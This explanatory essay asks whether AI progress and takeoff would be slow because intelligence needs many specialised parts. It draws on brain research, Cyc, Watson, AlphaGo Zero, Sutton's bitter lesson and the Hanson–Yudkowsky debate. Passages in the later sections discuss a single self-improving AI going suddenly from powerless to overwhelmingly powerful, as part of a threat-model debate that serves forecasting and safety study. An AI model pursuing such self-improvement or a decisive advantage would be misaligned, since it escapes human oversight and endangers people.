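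The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker evidence about how many components human intelligence has in total. A chimpanzee already sees, remembers, climbs, tracks rivals and learns from its mother. If those abilities rest on thousands of specialised mechanisms, humans inherited them. The short distance between chimpanzees and humans therefore supports the idea that the last step to human-level intelligence was small, but not that intelligence is simple. Tomasik accepts that the changes needed to turn a chimpanzee's intelligence into a human's may have been modest, although the resulting difference in behaviour is huge.

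### The case for a mind made of modules

Some psychologists and philosophers think the mind consists mostly or entirely of specialised mechanisms, a view known as massive modularity. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a narrower claim in 1983. He argued that perception and language are modular but that general reasoning can't be, because a person deciding what to believe can draw on anything they know. Someone deciding whether to cancel a picnic, for example, might consider the clouds, a friend's mood and the price of train tickets.

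The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued that a completely general learner could not begin to learn. It would have too many possibilities to consider and no general way to tell success from failure, because a good choice of food and a good choice of mate have little in common. They reasoned that evolution would have favoured mechanisms with the right assumptions for each problem built in.

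Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides read D, F, 3 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, and usually fewer than a quarter of people get it. In another version, each card has a person's drink on one side and their age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult. About three quarters of people correctly check the beer drinker and the child. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have an evolved mechanism for catching cheats.

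The anthropologist Dan Sperber and two colleagues argued that the wording of the puzzle affects which cards seem relevant, and that this explains the results without a cheat detector. Sperber is himself a leading defender of massive modularity. Practice could also explain the results, since most adults have far more experience with rules about behaviour than with rules about letters and numbers.

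The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued more broadly that if Herbert Simon was right about how complex systems evolve, a complex mind should have separable parts. To make this plausible for human thought, Carruthers loosened the definition of a module. His modules have distinct functions and can break down separately, but they may share parts and exchange a lot of information. This makes massive modularity easier to believe, but it also weakens the argument from modularity to a slow takeoff, because improving a shared part may improve every module that uses it.

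Language is the best candidate for specialised human machinery, as Chomsky has long argued. Deaf children in Nicaragua who came together in new schools from the late 1970s created a sign language with its own grammar, which no adult had taught them. Chimpanzees raised by people and taught to sign have never got far beyond short strings of signs. So human children must start with something that chimpanzees lack. It could be a detailed set of mechanisms for grammar, or a stronger general ability to find structure combined with an urge to communicate.

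### A toolbox has no wardrobe-builder

People can do physics, write software and fly helicopters, though none of these abilities helped our ancestors survive on the savannah. Byrnes treats this as evidence for a common algorithm. The world's eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and if one of them wants to do industrial design, they can learn. A person controlling an unfamiliar robot gets much better within a few hours, without needing a new brain design.

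Specialised mechanisms could produce new skills by working together. A physicist, for example, might combine a mechanism for imagining objects in space with others for estimating quantities, following sentences and tracing causes. Each mechanism could be old even though physics is new. People's ability to learn new skills therefore rules out only a mind with a separate inborn module for every skill, which hardly anyone believes in.

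If the mind's components handle subtasks that different skills share, the number of components depends on the number of subtasks, which may be far smaller than the number of skills. Suppose 10,000 skills draw on 200 mechanisms, and each skill uses five of them. Each mechanism then serves 250 skills on average, so improving one could improve about 250 skills at once. If tuning a mechanism takes 100 trials, tuning all 200 takes 20,000 trials, compared with a million if every skill had its own mechanism.

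A change to a shared mechanism could also damage some of the abilities that rely on it. For example, one that helps a person judge distances when throwing might make them worse at threading a needle, so someone tuning the mechanism has to test it on many tasks. In terms of the NK model, shared mechanisms reduce the number of parts and increase the coupling between them.

Even if the brain is a toolbox of specialised mechanisms, something in it must decide which ones to use for a new problem and how to combine their results. The toolbox analogy doesn't explain how this happens. If choosing and combining mechanisms is the hard part of intelligence, a single improvement to that process could matter more than improvements to dozens of individual mechanisms. We can't tell from the range of human abilities alone whether the process is simple, because a general learner and a large set of specialised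 mechanisms would both be able to do physics.

### The most varied cells are below the cortex

Dozens of older structures lie beneath the cortex. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heartbeat and many reflexes. The hypothalamus regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and sex. If the brain contains much specialised inborn machinery, these structures are a likely place to find it.

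In October 2023 an international project published the most detailed survey of human brain cells so far, in 21 papers. For its central atlas, researchers analysed more than three million cells from about 100 places in three people's brains. According to the Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy*, they sorted the cells by gene activity into 461 clusters, then divided those into 3,313 finer types.

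*New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (Axios, 2023) reported that the brainstem and hypothalamus have many more types of neuron than the cortex. Researchers had long expected the cortex to be the most complex, Ed Lein, who led several of the studies, told Technology Networks in *World First Human Brain Atlas Reveals New Cell Types*. One group, called splatter neurons because of how they looked on a plot, accounts for 1,145 of the 3,313 types, and no other group has as many as 250. Most splatter neurons come from the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. The researchers found 147 types in a single small region that relays signals about taste, breathing and temperature.

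A later paper, *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain*, identified the same unusually varied neurons in a separate sample of more than 30,000. Mice show a similar pattern. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* reports remarkably high diversity in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus.

The raw counts exaggerate the contrast somewhat. In another mouse atlas, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, the types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain differ less from one another than the types in the cortex do. A single cortical area also contains more types than many of the small structures below it. The lower brain's total is high partly because it has many small structures, each with its own types.

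Nobody can yet infer the number of algorithms in the brain from its 3,313 cell types, because several types may work together in one circuit, and cells of one type may learn quite different things in different places. Researchers also have only a dim idea of what the newly discovered cells do, as Zimmer (2023) wrote in The New York Times. But the pattern fits a brain in which genes specify a lot of detail below the cortex and leave more of the cortex to learning.

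### A general learner with inborn guidance

The evidence so far suggests that the brain is somewhere between one learning algorithm and thousands of specialised ones. The cortex may be mostly a general learner, while many inborn circuits elsewhere direct its attention and determine what counts as success. Byrnes holds a version of this view. In earlier writing he divided the brain into a learning part, which he estimated at 96 percent of its volume, and a "steering" part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies drives and reflexes.

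This arrangement would answer Cosmides and Tooby's objection that a general learner can't tell success from failure. An inborn circuit can make sugar taste good and burns hurt without containing any knowledge of cooking. Inborn circuits can also influence what the learner sees. Newborn babies turn towards patterns that look like faces, so they soon get plenty of experience with real faces.

The slow-takeoff argument depends on which of these circuits an AI would need. It could do without many of them, since a program doesn't breathe, digest or keep itself warm. It needs reflexes for balance only if it has a body, and even then it might learn them. Developers can replace the baby's attraction to faces by choosing the training data themselves. Tomasik mentions reward learning in the basal ganglia and fear processing in the amygdala as specialised functions of the lower brain, but says it isn't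 clear how essential such parts are or how hard they would be to replace.

A system that learns by trial and error can hardly do without some counterpart to reward, and a poor one can stop it from learning at all. DeepMind's Atari player scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Programmers later made progress on the game by adding a form of curiosity, which rewards a program for exploring. Tomasik uses this as an example of AI advancing through small tweaks, but it is also an example of a general learner that lacked one piece of guidance. Finding such pieces may not take long if an AI needs ten of them, but if it needs a separate one for every few skills, programmers would still have a lot of tuning to do, even with a general learning algorithm.

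An AI without circuits for affection, guilt and shame might be dangerous, but it wouldn't necessarily be worse at mathematics or engineering. Developers who care only about ability could leave these circuits out, so counting them in humans doesn't help much in estimating how many circuits a capable machine needs.

### Culture as accumulated content

The brain of a physicist today is much like that of a hunter 10,000 years ago, but the physicist also has calculus, written language, laboratory methods and other people's results. Tomasik argues that this store of culture developed by trial and error, much as genes do, and calls it "the new genome". On this view, human achievements rely on a vast amount of specialised content that took a long time to accumulate, rather than on a fully general intelligence. A person who grew up alone probably couldn't invent general relativity, and Tomasik thinks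 a single human-level AI probably couldn't either.

Robin Hanson also credits culture with much of humanity's advantage over other apes. This fits his view that details matter more than architecture. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Hanson says that an AI project would have to improve at "hundreds of specific kinds of learning" to become much better at learning, and that this is very hard for a small team.

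Culture can account for the gap between people and chimpanzees without thousands of new inborn algorithms. It also weakens the argument that the brain must have a powerful general learning algorithm because humans worked out physics, since no single brain did so. But knowledge that took a long time to discover can be quick to copy. Humanity needed at least 10,000 years to get from the first farms to modern engineering, and a student needs about 20 years to learn enough to contribute. An AI that trains on what people have already written can copy a large part of this knowledge without having to rediscover it.

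To get far beyond human level, AI systems would have to discover things that humans haven't, and Tomasik's point about slow trial and error could apply to that. How strongly it applies depends on why human culture grew slowly. Some of the delay came from experiments that took time to run, such as waiting for a harvest. Much of it arose because people were few, lived short lives, forgot things and rarely met anyone with a better idea. A large population of AI systems that exchange results immediately would still have to wait for experiments to finish, but it would avoid most of the other delays.

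### What a single working brain can prove

The human brain shows that at least one physical design produces human-level intelligence, and the genome that encodes it fits in less than 800 megabytes. Its parts are therefore sufficient for intelligence, but they may not all be necessary. The brain had to grow from a single cell, run on about 20 watts and keep an animal alive at every stage. An engineer has none of these constraints and might need far fewer components. An engineer might also need more, if the cortex's learning algorithm proves hard to copy and a collection of cruder methods has to replace it.

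Even if intelligence has only a few parts, they could take a long time to find. A ten-digit code is short enough to memorise, but guessing it can take ten billion tries. Byrnes, who believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, says that nobody knows how the cortex works despite decades of research and billions of dollars. Dozens of theories about its layers conflict. He compares the situation to causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework. The search for a simple core could therefore delay human-level AI for a long time without slowing the takeoff that follows.

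## How learned systems replaced hand-built components in AI

AI researchers have tried to produce intelligence both by writing specialised parts and by using general methods that learn. For several tasks, engineers first built a system from many hand-made parts and later replaced it with a learned one. These cases show how much of the work went into tuning parts, and whether that tuning was necessary.

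### Cyc

The largest attempt to build a mind by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984. He wanted to give a computer common sense by having people write it down in logic. Typical entries are that people have to be awake to eat and that half a table isn't a table (Lenat, 1995). Encyclopedias leave such things out because every reader knows them.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff found this knowledge. They read ordinary text and asked what the writer had taken for granted. In a sentence about a horse entering a barn, "its head" means the horse's head and "its roof" means the barn's roof, so Cyc needed to contain the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs. An employee would generalise each fact as far as possible (animals have heads), write it in logic and check it by hand.

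Cyc took four decades and 2,000 person-years of work. Yuxi Liu, in an essay excerpted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), puts the total at about 30 million of these assertions and the cost at $200 million. That is roughly $7 and eight minutes of work per assertion.

Generalising saved the staff from writing about a hundred million separate rules, such as that a moose isn't a mouse, to distinguish every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. They instead loaded the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

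Cyc's designers had less success with reasoning. They first looked for a single fast procedure that could draw conclusions from everything in the database, but never found one. Instead they wrote specialised reasoners, such as one for quadratic equations and another for balancing chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The general theorem prover remained as a last resort until the staff noticed that it had timed out on over a million queries in a row. They switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

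Cyc's history supports part of Tomasik's argument. Its builders wanted generality but ended up writing over a thousand special-purpose parts. When Lenat's company, Cycorp, tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the reporting chains grew longer.

But Lenat never meant the handwork to last. He expected that once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading and by running its own experiments. He was forecasting a long early phase followed by much faster progress, but the faster progress didn't happen. In 2016, after 31 years, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* announced that Cyc was ready for use, but it still couldn't teach itself as Lenat had planned.

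Liu considers the Cyc project a failure. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it a magnificent experiment, though he never managed to use Cyc himself. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, doesn't expect anyone to use Cyc as it stands, but thinks researchers still have to achieve what Lenat was attempting. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) reports that Cyc met a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp, possibly because it was a closed system.

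### Watson

IBM's Watson was a more successful collection of parts. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two best-known champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, finishing with $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600.

Watson processed each clue in stages. Some programs parsed the clue and worked out what sort of answer it called for, such as a city or a film. Others searched a large store of text for candidate answers, often finding hundreds. More than 50 scoring components then rated every candidate. One checked whether it was the right sort of answer, another whether the dates fitted, and another how closely the grammar of a supporting passage matched the clue. A final program turned the scores into a confidence level, and Watson buzzed only if that level was high enough.

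David Ferrucci, who led IBM's Watson project, and his colleagues reported in 2010 that a core team of about 20 researchers had taken three years to reach the level of human experts at Jeopardy!. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Brian Tomasik roughly estimates 15 people over about four years, and cites rumours that the budget was between $50 million and $150 million. Both staffing estimates come to about 60 person-years, a small fraction of what Cyc took.

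One reason may be that the scorers were only loosely coupled. A researcher could add one, rerun the system on old *Jeopardy!* questions, and keep the new scorer if the results improved. The team ran thousands of such experiments. Watson's scorers were engineered by hand, but its final program learned from past questions how much weight to give each one.

Moving Watson to a new subject was much harder. MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Texas, spent $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for doctors, then shelved it without using it to treat patients. Management problems contributed to the failure, so the case is weak evidence about the software, but medicine did require a lot of new preparation.

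### Translation with one network

Until 2016, Google Translate also worked in stages. One program matched words in documents with words in their human translations. Another used these matches to build a huge table of phrases and their likely translations. Other models handled changes in word order and scored how fluent the output was. The programs learned all this from data, but people designed the stages and improved each one separately.

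In September 2016, Google announced a replacement, a single neural network that took in a sentence and produced its translation. Engineers trained the whole network end to end, which means that they adjusted all of it towards one goal, matching the work of human translators. In tests on simple, isolated sentences, it made about 60 percent fewer errors than the old system on several pairs of languages. Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, later said that the code had shrunk from about 500,000 lines to 500. (This flatters the new system, since the 500 lines call on a large general-purpose software library.)

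Later that year, Google researchers trained one network on many languages at once, adding to each input a marker for the desired output language. After training on Japanese–English and Korean–English examples, the network could translate directly between Japanese and Korean, though networks trained on direct examples generally do better. Google Translate then covered 103 languages, which makes 10,506 possible directions. If each direction needed its own tuning, adding one more language would mean tuning 206 more directions. With a shared network, engineers mostly need to add data.

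Older speech recognisers combined a model of sounds, a hand-made pronunciation dictionary and a model of likely word sequences. In 2015 the Chinese company Baidu replaced most of these components with one neural network, Deep Speech 2, and used nearly the same design for English and Mandarin.

### What AlphaGo Zero left out

These systems changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell what the separate parts had contributed. Go provides a cleaner test, because DeepMind built several versions of the same program and measured the differences.

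In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described a successor called AlphaGo Zero. They had removed most of the specialised parts:

| | AlphaGo Lee (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of training games | Human experts, then games against itself | Games against itself only |
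| Description of the board | Stones plus hand-made features | Stones only |
| Neural networks | One to suggest moves, another to judge who is winning | One for both jobs |
| Quick play-outs to the end of the game | Yes, guided by hand-made features | None |
| Google's AI chips used in play | 48 | 4 |

AlphaGo Zero's network began with random settings. For each move, a search procedure used the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations, and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. The training program then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The better network made the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeated. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for months. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0.

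To find out which changes mattered, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games. Two designs used separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions, and two used one network for both. Within each pair, one design used AlphaGo Lee's older type of layer and the other used newer "residual" layers, which add their input to their output, making very deep networks easier to train. They compared the results in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games.

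The newer layers added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks added about 600 more, so merging two specialised components helped about as much as a major improvement in network design. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97 percent of games. Silver and colleagues attribute some of the gain from merging to faster computation, but more to the fact that a network with two jobs has to form a representation of the board that suits both. Sharing improved the program as a whole, even though the merged network was slightly worse at predicting moves, whereas links between parts mostly cause trouble in the dial-tuning examples.

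Human knowledge turned out to be unnecessary. A network of the same design, trained on human games, was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. DeepMind's intermediate version, AlphaGo Master, combined the new algorithm and network design with human games and hand-made features. Its Elo rating was 4,858, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 5,185 for a larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. AlphaGo Master therefore already had most of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee, but AlphaGo Zero was stronger still without the human games or hand-made features.

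AlphaGo Zero still relied on more than its learned network. Without its search procedure, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. The designers also supplied the rules, the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotating a position doesn't change its value.

They still had some tuning to do. They borrowed the network's design from image recognition and used an automatic optimiser to choose the search settings. Outsiders who wanted to repeat the work had to rediscover some of these choices. For example, *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation, identified several important settings that DeepMind's description of a follow-up program had left ambiguous. But these were settings of one general procedure, not hundreds of rules about Go.

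Silver (2017) presented the follow-up, AlphaZero, as a more generic version of the same algorithm. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported that it had taught itself chess, shogi and Go and beaten a world-champion program in each. The chess result was less clear-cut because AlphaZero ran on much more powerful hardware than its opponent, Stockfish. One online commenter estimated that Stockfish might have done about as well with the same computing power. Stockfish itself has since moved to a learned method of judging positions. Its developers added a small neural network in 2020, and in 2024 they released a version without the old hand-written method.

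### What Go proves about everything else

AlphaGo Zero revived an old argument between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about whether a single AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) treated the result as evidence against Hanson's position. As he understood that position, adapting AI to any field should require accumulated knowledge and many special components, which a whole economy of companies would develop and trade. DeepMind instead discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and built a stronger program. In about two years, Go programs had gone from no threat to professionals to far beyond their reach, without redesigning themselves.

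Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that outperform humans at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool, and as little evidence of how many a general intelligence would need. In his experience, programmers solve most real problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is the hard part. He wanted evidence from systems with broad abilities, of which the human brain was arguably the only strong example.

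Tomasik had already answered similar remarks that Yudkowsky made about the earlier AlphaGo. Tomasik accepted that a new general tool can make many specialised ones obsolete at once, but thought this had happened in Go because the game's world is simple. A player sees the entire board, the legal moves are few, and the rules define the result exactly. He wrote that no small project could reproduce the data and fine-tuned algorithms behind Google search, so an AI would have to use search as an outside service. He expected the hardest part of general intelligence to be connecting narrow modules and choosing between them, and doubted that scaling up existing methods would avoid this problem.

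Hanson was right that one game can't establish how many tools general intelligence needs. But his count omits the several existing tools that AlphaGo Zero made unnecessary. Tomasik's objection is harder to answer from Go alone, because a program that can play millions of games against itself, with a perfect scorer, has an advantage that doctors and diplomats lack. Only evidence from broader systems could settle the argument.

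### The bitter lesson

In March 2019 Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), published a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own knowledge into their systems, which helped for a while, until a method based on large-scale search or learning overtook them. He called the lesson bitter because researchers had found building in their knowledge more satisfying.

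Sutton wrote that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and concluded that people should stop trying to write those contents down and instead build methods that can discover them. So he could accept most of Chomsky's picture of a detailed, specialised mind and still reject the idea that engineers have to supply the details.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that the successful systems contained plenty of human design. For example, engineers structured image-recognition networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears. His point is fair, and the AlphaGo comparison supports it, since residual layers, a human invention, added over 600 points. But one such invention can improve many abilities, unlike a rule about horses' heads.

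Sutton isn't sure that language models are a success for his lesson, though people often cite them as its greatest one. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but also a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He and David Silver had made a similar case that April in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that learning from human text departs from Sutton's ideal, but defended it as a practical way to give a network a good starting point, a bit like what evolution gives animals. Neither side proposes going back to hand-written components.

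### One model for many jobs

In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 provided the kind of evidence Hanson had asked for. It was a network with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern stressed its simple, uniform design, which was already two years old. Yet GPT-3 could do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and complete analogies after seeing a few examples in its instructions. It also answered 71 percent of a standard set of trivia questions without a search engine or any of Watson's scorers.

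Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of GPT-3 as of AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 could attempt a wide range of tasks, but he noted that specialised systems still beat it on many of them.

The gap has since closed in many fields. In 2024 DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. The systems scored 28 points out of 42, silver-medal level. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini read the problems in ordinary English, finished within the contest's limit of four and a half hours per session and scored 35, gold-medal level. Google had tuned this version with extra training in mathematics, but it didn't need a separate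 system for geometry.

Learned systems also replaced hand-written rules for common sense. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus complained that ChatGPT, when asked whether Romeo dies during *Romeo and Juliet*, answered that there was no way to know. They thought language models would need to be combined with a system like Cyc. Today's models routinely answer such questions correctly, even though their developers didn't write down the answers as rules.

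So Tomasik was too pessimistic about scaling up, but he was right about search. Language models still use search engines, calculators and other programs through a scaffold, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools. Developers still do a good deal of work on particular skills, but they no longer need to write a separate mechanism for each one.

### Specialised parts that nobody wrote

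A network that starts out uniform doesn't stay that way. Gwern suggests why specialised algorithms should appear. Early in training, the easiest way for a network to predict sums is to memorise them. But the internet contains far too many sums to memorise, so beyond a certain point an algorithm for addition takes up less room than a table of answers, and training favours the algorithm.

Researchers have since found such algorithms inside working models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas and then answers Austin. When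 the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so much of the model's structure remains unknown.

Some developers design models so that their parts can specialise. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese laboratory released in December 2024, has 58 such layers with 256 selectable experts in each, or 14,848 in total. Its designers chose these numbers and found a way to spread the work evenly, but they didn't decide what each expert would do. In an open model called OLMoE, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that some experts dealt mainly with scientific papers or with computer code. In other models, the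 experts don't divide the work by subjects that people would recognise.

At 100 trials each, tuning 14,848 experts separately would take about 1.5 million trials. DeepSeek trained them all together in about two months, on 2,048 chips. This is possible because training adjusts all the parameters at once, whereas the searcher in Kauffman's NK model tests one change at a time. After each batch of examples, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change to every parameter would affect the error, and the program uses the results to update the parameters. The calculation takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network on those examples. The version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for three days had more than 20 million parameters, and its training took only 700,000 of these updates. Testing each parameter separately just once would have taken about thirty times as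 many steps.

Learned components can still depend heavily on one another. A 2025 study of "super experts" by Zunhai Su and colleagues found that removing just three of the 6,144 experts in the model Qwen3-30B-A3B made it produce repetitive, uninformative text. An engineer who tried to improve that model one expert at a time would face the same coupling problems as Intel's chip designers. Backpropagation works better because it adjusts the linked parts together.

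The premise that each component needs its own tuning is false for learned systems, at least if tuning means separate trials by an engineer. A mind can contain thousands of specialised parts, as Chomsky and Gallistel believe, even if its developers tune only the process that creates them. That process can still be slow and expensive. DeepSeek's two months cover only the final training run, not the earlier experiments on designs, data and settings that made it work.

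## Whether AI progress comes from a few large ideas or many small ones

Backpropagation adjusts millions of parameters at once, but people had to invent both it and the networks it trains. Such progress could come mainly from a few large ideas or from many small improvements. Lumpiness is the share of progress that comes from the large ideas, and it affects how far one AI project can get ahead of the rest.

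Suppose every laboratory gains 50 points of ability a year on average. If each discovery is worth one point, a laboratory will usually finish the year within about ten points of that average. If each discovery is worth 100 points, most laboratories will find nothing in a given year, and a laboratory that makes one will gain two years' average progress at once.

Lumpiness also affects how much warning people get. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson supposed that human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it depends on one huge discovery, he said, that discovery has about a 1 in 200 chance of happening next year. If it depends on a great many small ones, it will take two centuries, give or take about 10 percent, and people will have some idea of how far they have got.

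The link to the speed of takeoff is weaker. Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers, but across the whole world economy rather than inside one project. Small improvements can also add up quickly if enough human or AI researchers are producing them.

### Thousands of small insights

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both thought that programmers could build a machine intelligence from a few big insights and many small ones. They disagreed about how likely a single such system was to go suddenly and without warning from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

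Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. Hanson thought that if a small team with the right ideas could ever race ahead of everyone else, it should have been this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key ideas would have saved it, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

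Hanson made a similar point by comparing minds to cities. Nobody expects a planner to discover a theory of cities and use it to build a city vastly better than all the others, because a city works well when people get many details right. Those details also depend on one another, so a complete redesign would probably break more than it fixed.

By 2014 Hanson had restated the argument in terms of software modules. He reasoned that a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so a much better system needs much better versions of thousands of modules. He thought this was far more innovation than an effort the size of the Manhattan Project could produce. In nine years of AI research, he had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. He also thought that most good software ideas became practical only once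 hardware was cheap enough to run them.

Even a large idea may not give its inventors a large lead. In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson pointed out that the first farmers and the first industrialists gained a significant advantage but not a decisive one, because others copied them fairly quickly. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) still described very lumpy advances as rare, along with technologies that broadly improve abilities and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. One reader replied that lumpy advances and broad improvements in abilities probably go together. If so, the combination is less unlikely than if they were independent.

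### Why Yudkowsky expected leaps

Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems much easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. He thought progress in any one field tends to be choppy, with large insights followed by long periods of small improvements.

Yudkowsky also argued from human evolution. Natural selection works through small changes, without insight, yet our ancestors' brains didn't take longer and longer to improve. Human intelligence didn't require a thousand times as many genes as a chimpanzee's, or a hundred times as much computing power. He concluded that the search for better brain designs hadn't run into diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report reprinted in the same book, he asked more broadly how much ability a mind gains when it reinvests its ability in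 improving itself. After reading part of the report, Hanson wrote that it confirmed their disagreement about architecture, which Yudkowsky thought was very important and Hanson did not.

However, the evidence from evolution concerns the benefits of better brains, and we can infer little from it about the size of the steps. Natural selection seems to have reached human intelligence through a great many small changes, which fits Hanson's picture of innovation quite well.

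Yudkowsky's case also depends on feedback. He compared a self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction grows if each neutron releases 1.0006 new ones on average and dies out if it releases 0.9994. Similarly, a program that rewrites itself might become 50 percent faster once and then never improve again. Small improvements could also cause an explosion if each one made the next a little easier to find, so a fast takeoff doesn't strictly require large ideas. Large ideas matter more to his claim that the explosion would happen in one place.

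### Citations, locomotives and ships

Hanson proposed using citations to measure lumpiness. If a field depends on a few large advances, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (Hanson 2018) cites a *Science* article that found the same distribution of citations in most fields, after dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A few papers get many citations, but together they account for a fairly small fraction of the total.

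Hanson expected recent machine-learning papers to follow the same curve, and said he would reconsider if they didn't. AlphaGo Zero hadn't changed his mind. He argued that one large advance is no more surprising than one large earthquake, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Citations may be a poor measure of the size of an advance. The *Science* article explains the curve partly by the tendency of much-cited papers to attract more citations. This tendency could produce the same curve in every field, whatever the size of the underlying advances. Hanson acknowledged that the curve would also look the same everywhere if citations depended only on how an advance ranks within its field, but he thought this would be a surprising coincidence. Citations also miss advances that companies keep secret.

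Measurements of performance avoid some of these problems. Hanson recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date from about 1800. The line wasn't perfectly smooth, but no single jump made up much of the total improvement. In 2013, Katja Grace found a similar pattern in software for chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes her conclusion that improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over the years.

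Researchers at AI Impacts then looked for exceptions in 37 technological trends. They measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to achieve the same gain. By 2020 they had found ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress at once. These included the atomic bomb, measured by explosive power for its weight, and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 that was far larger than any ship before it. Such large jumps are uncommon, and they aren't always useful. The *Great Eastern*, for example, lost money as a passenger liner.

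### Taking a language model apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence about modern AI. It tries to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By that estimate, a developer in 2023 could match the performance of a model from 2012 with 1/22,000 as much computation.

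The researchers began with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributed. They took a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an older version, and trained it again. Then they compared how much computation the original and modified models needed to become equally good at predicting text.

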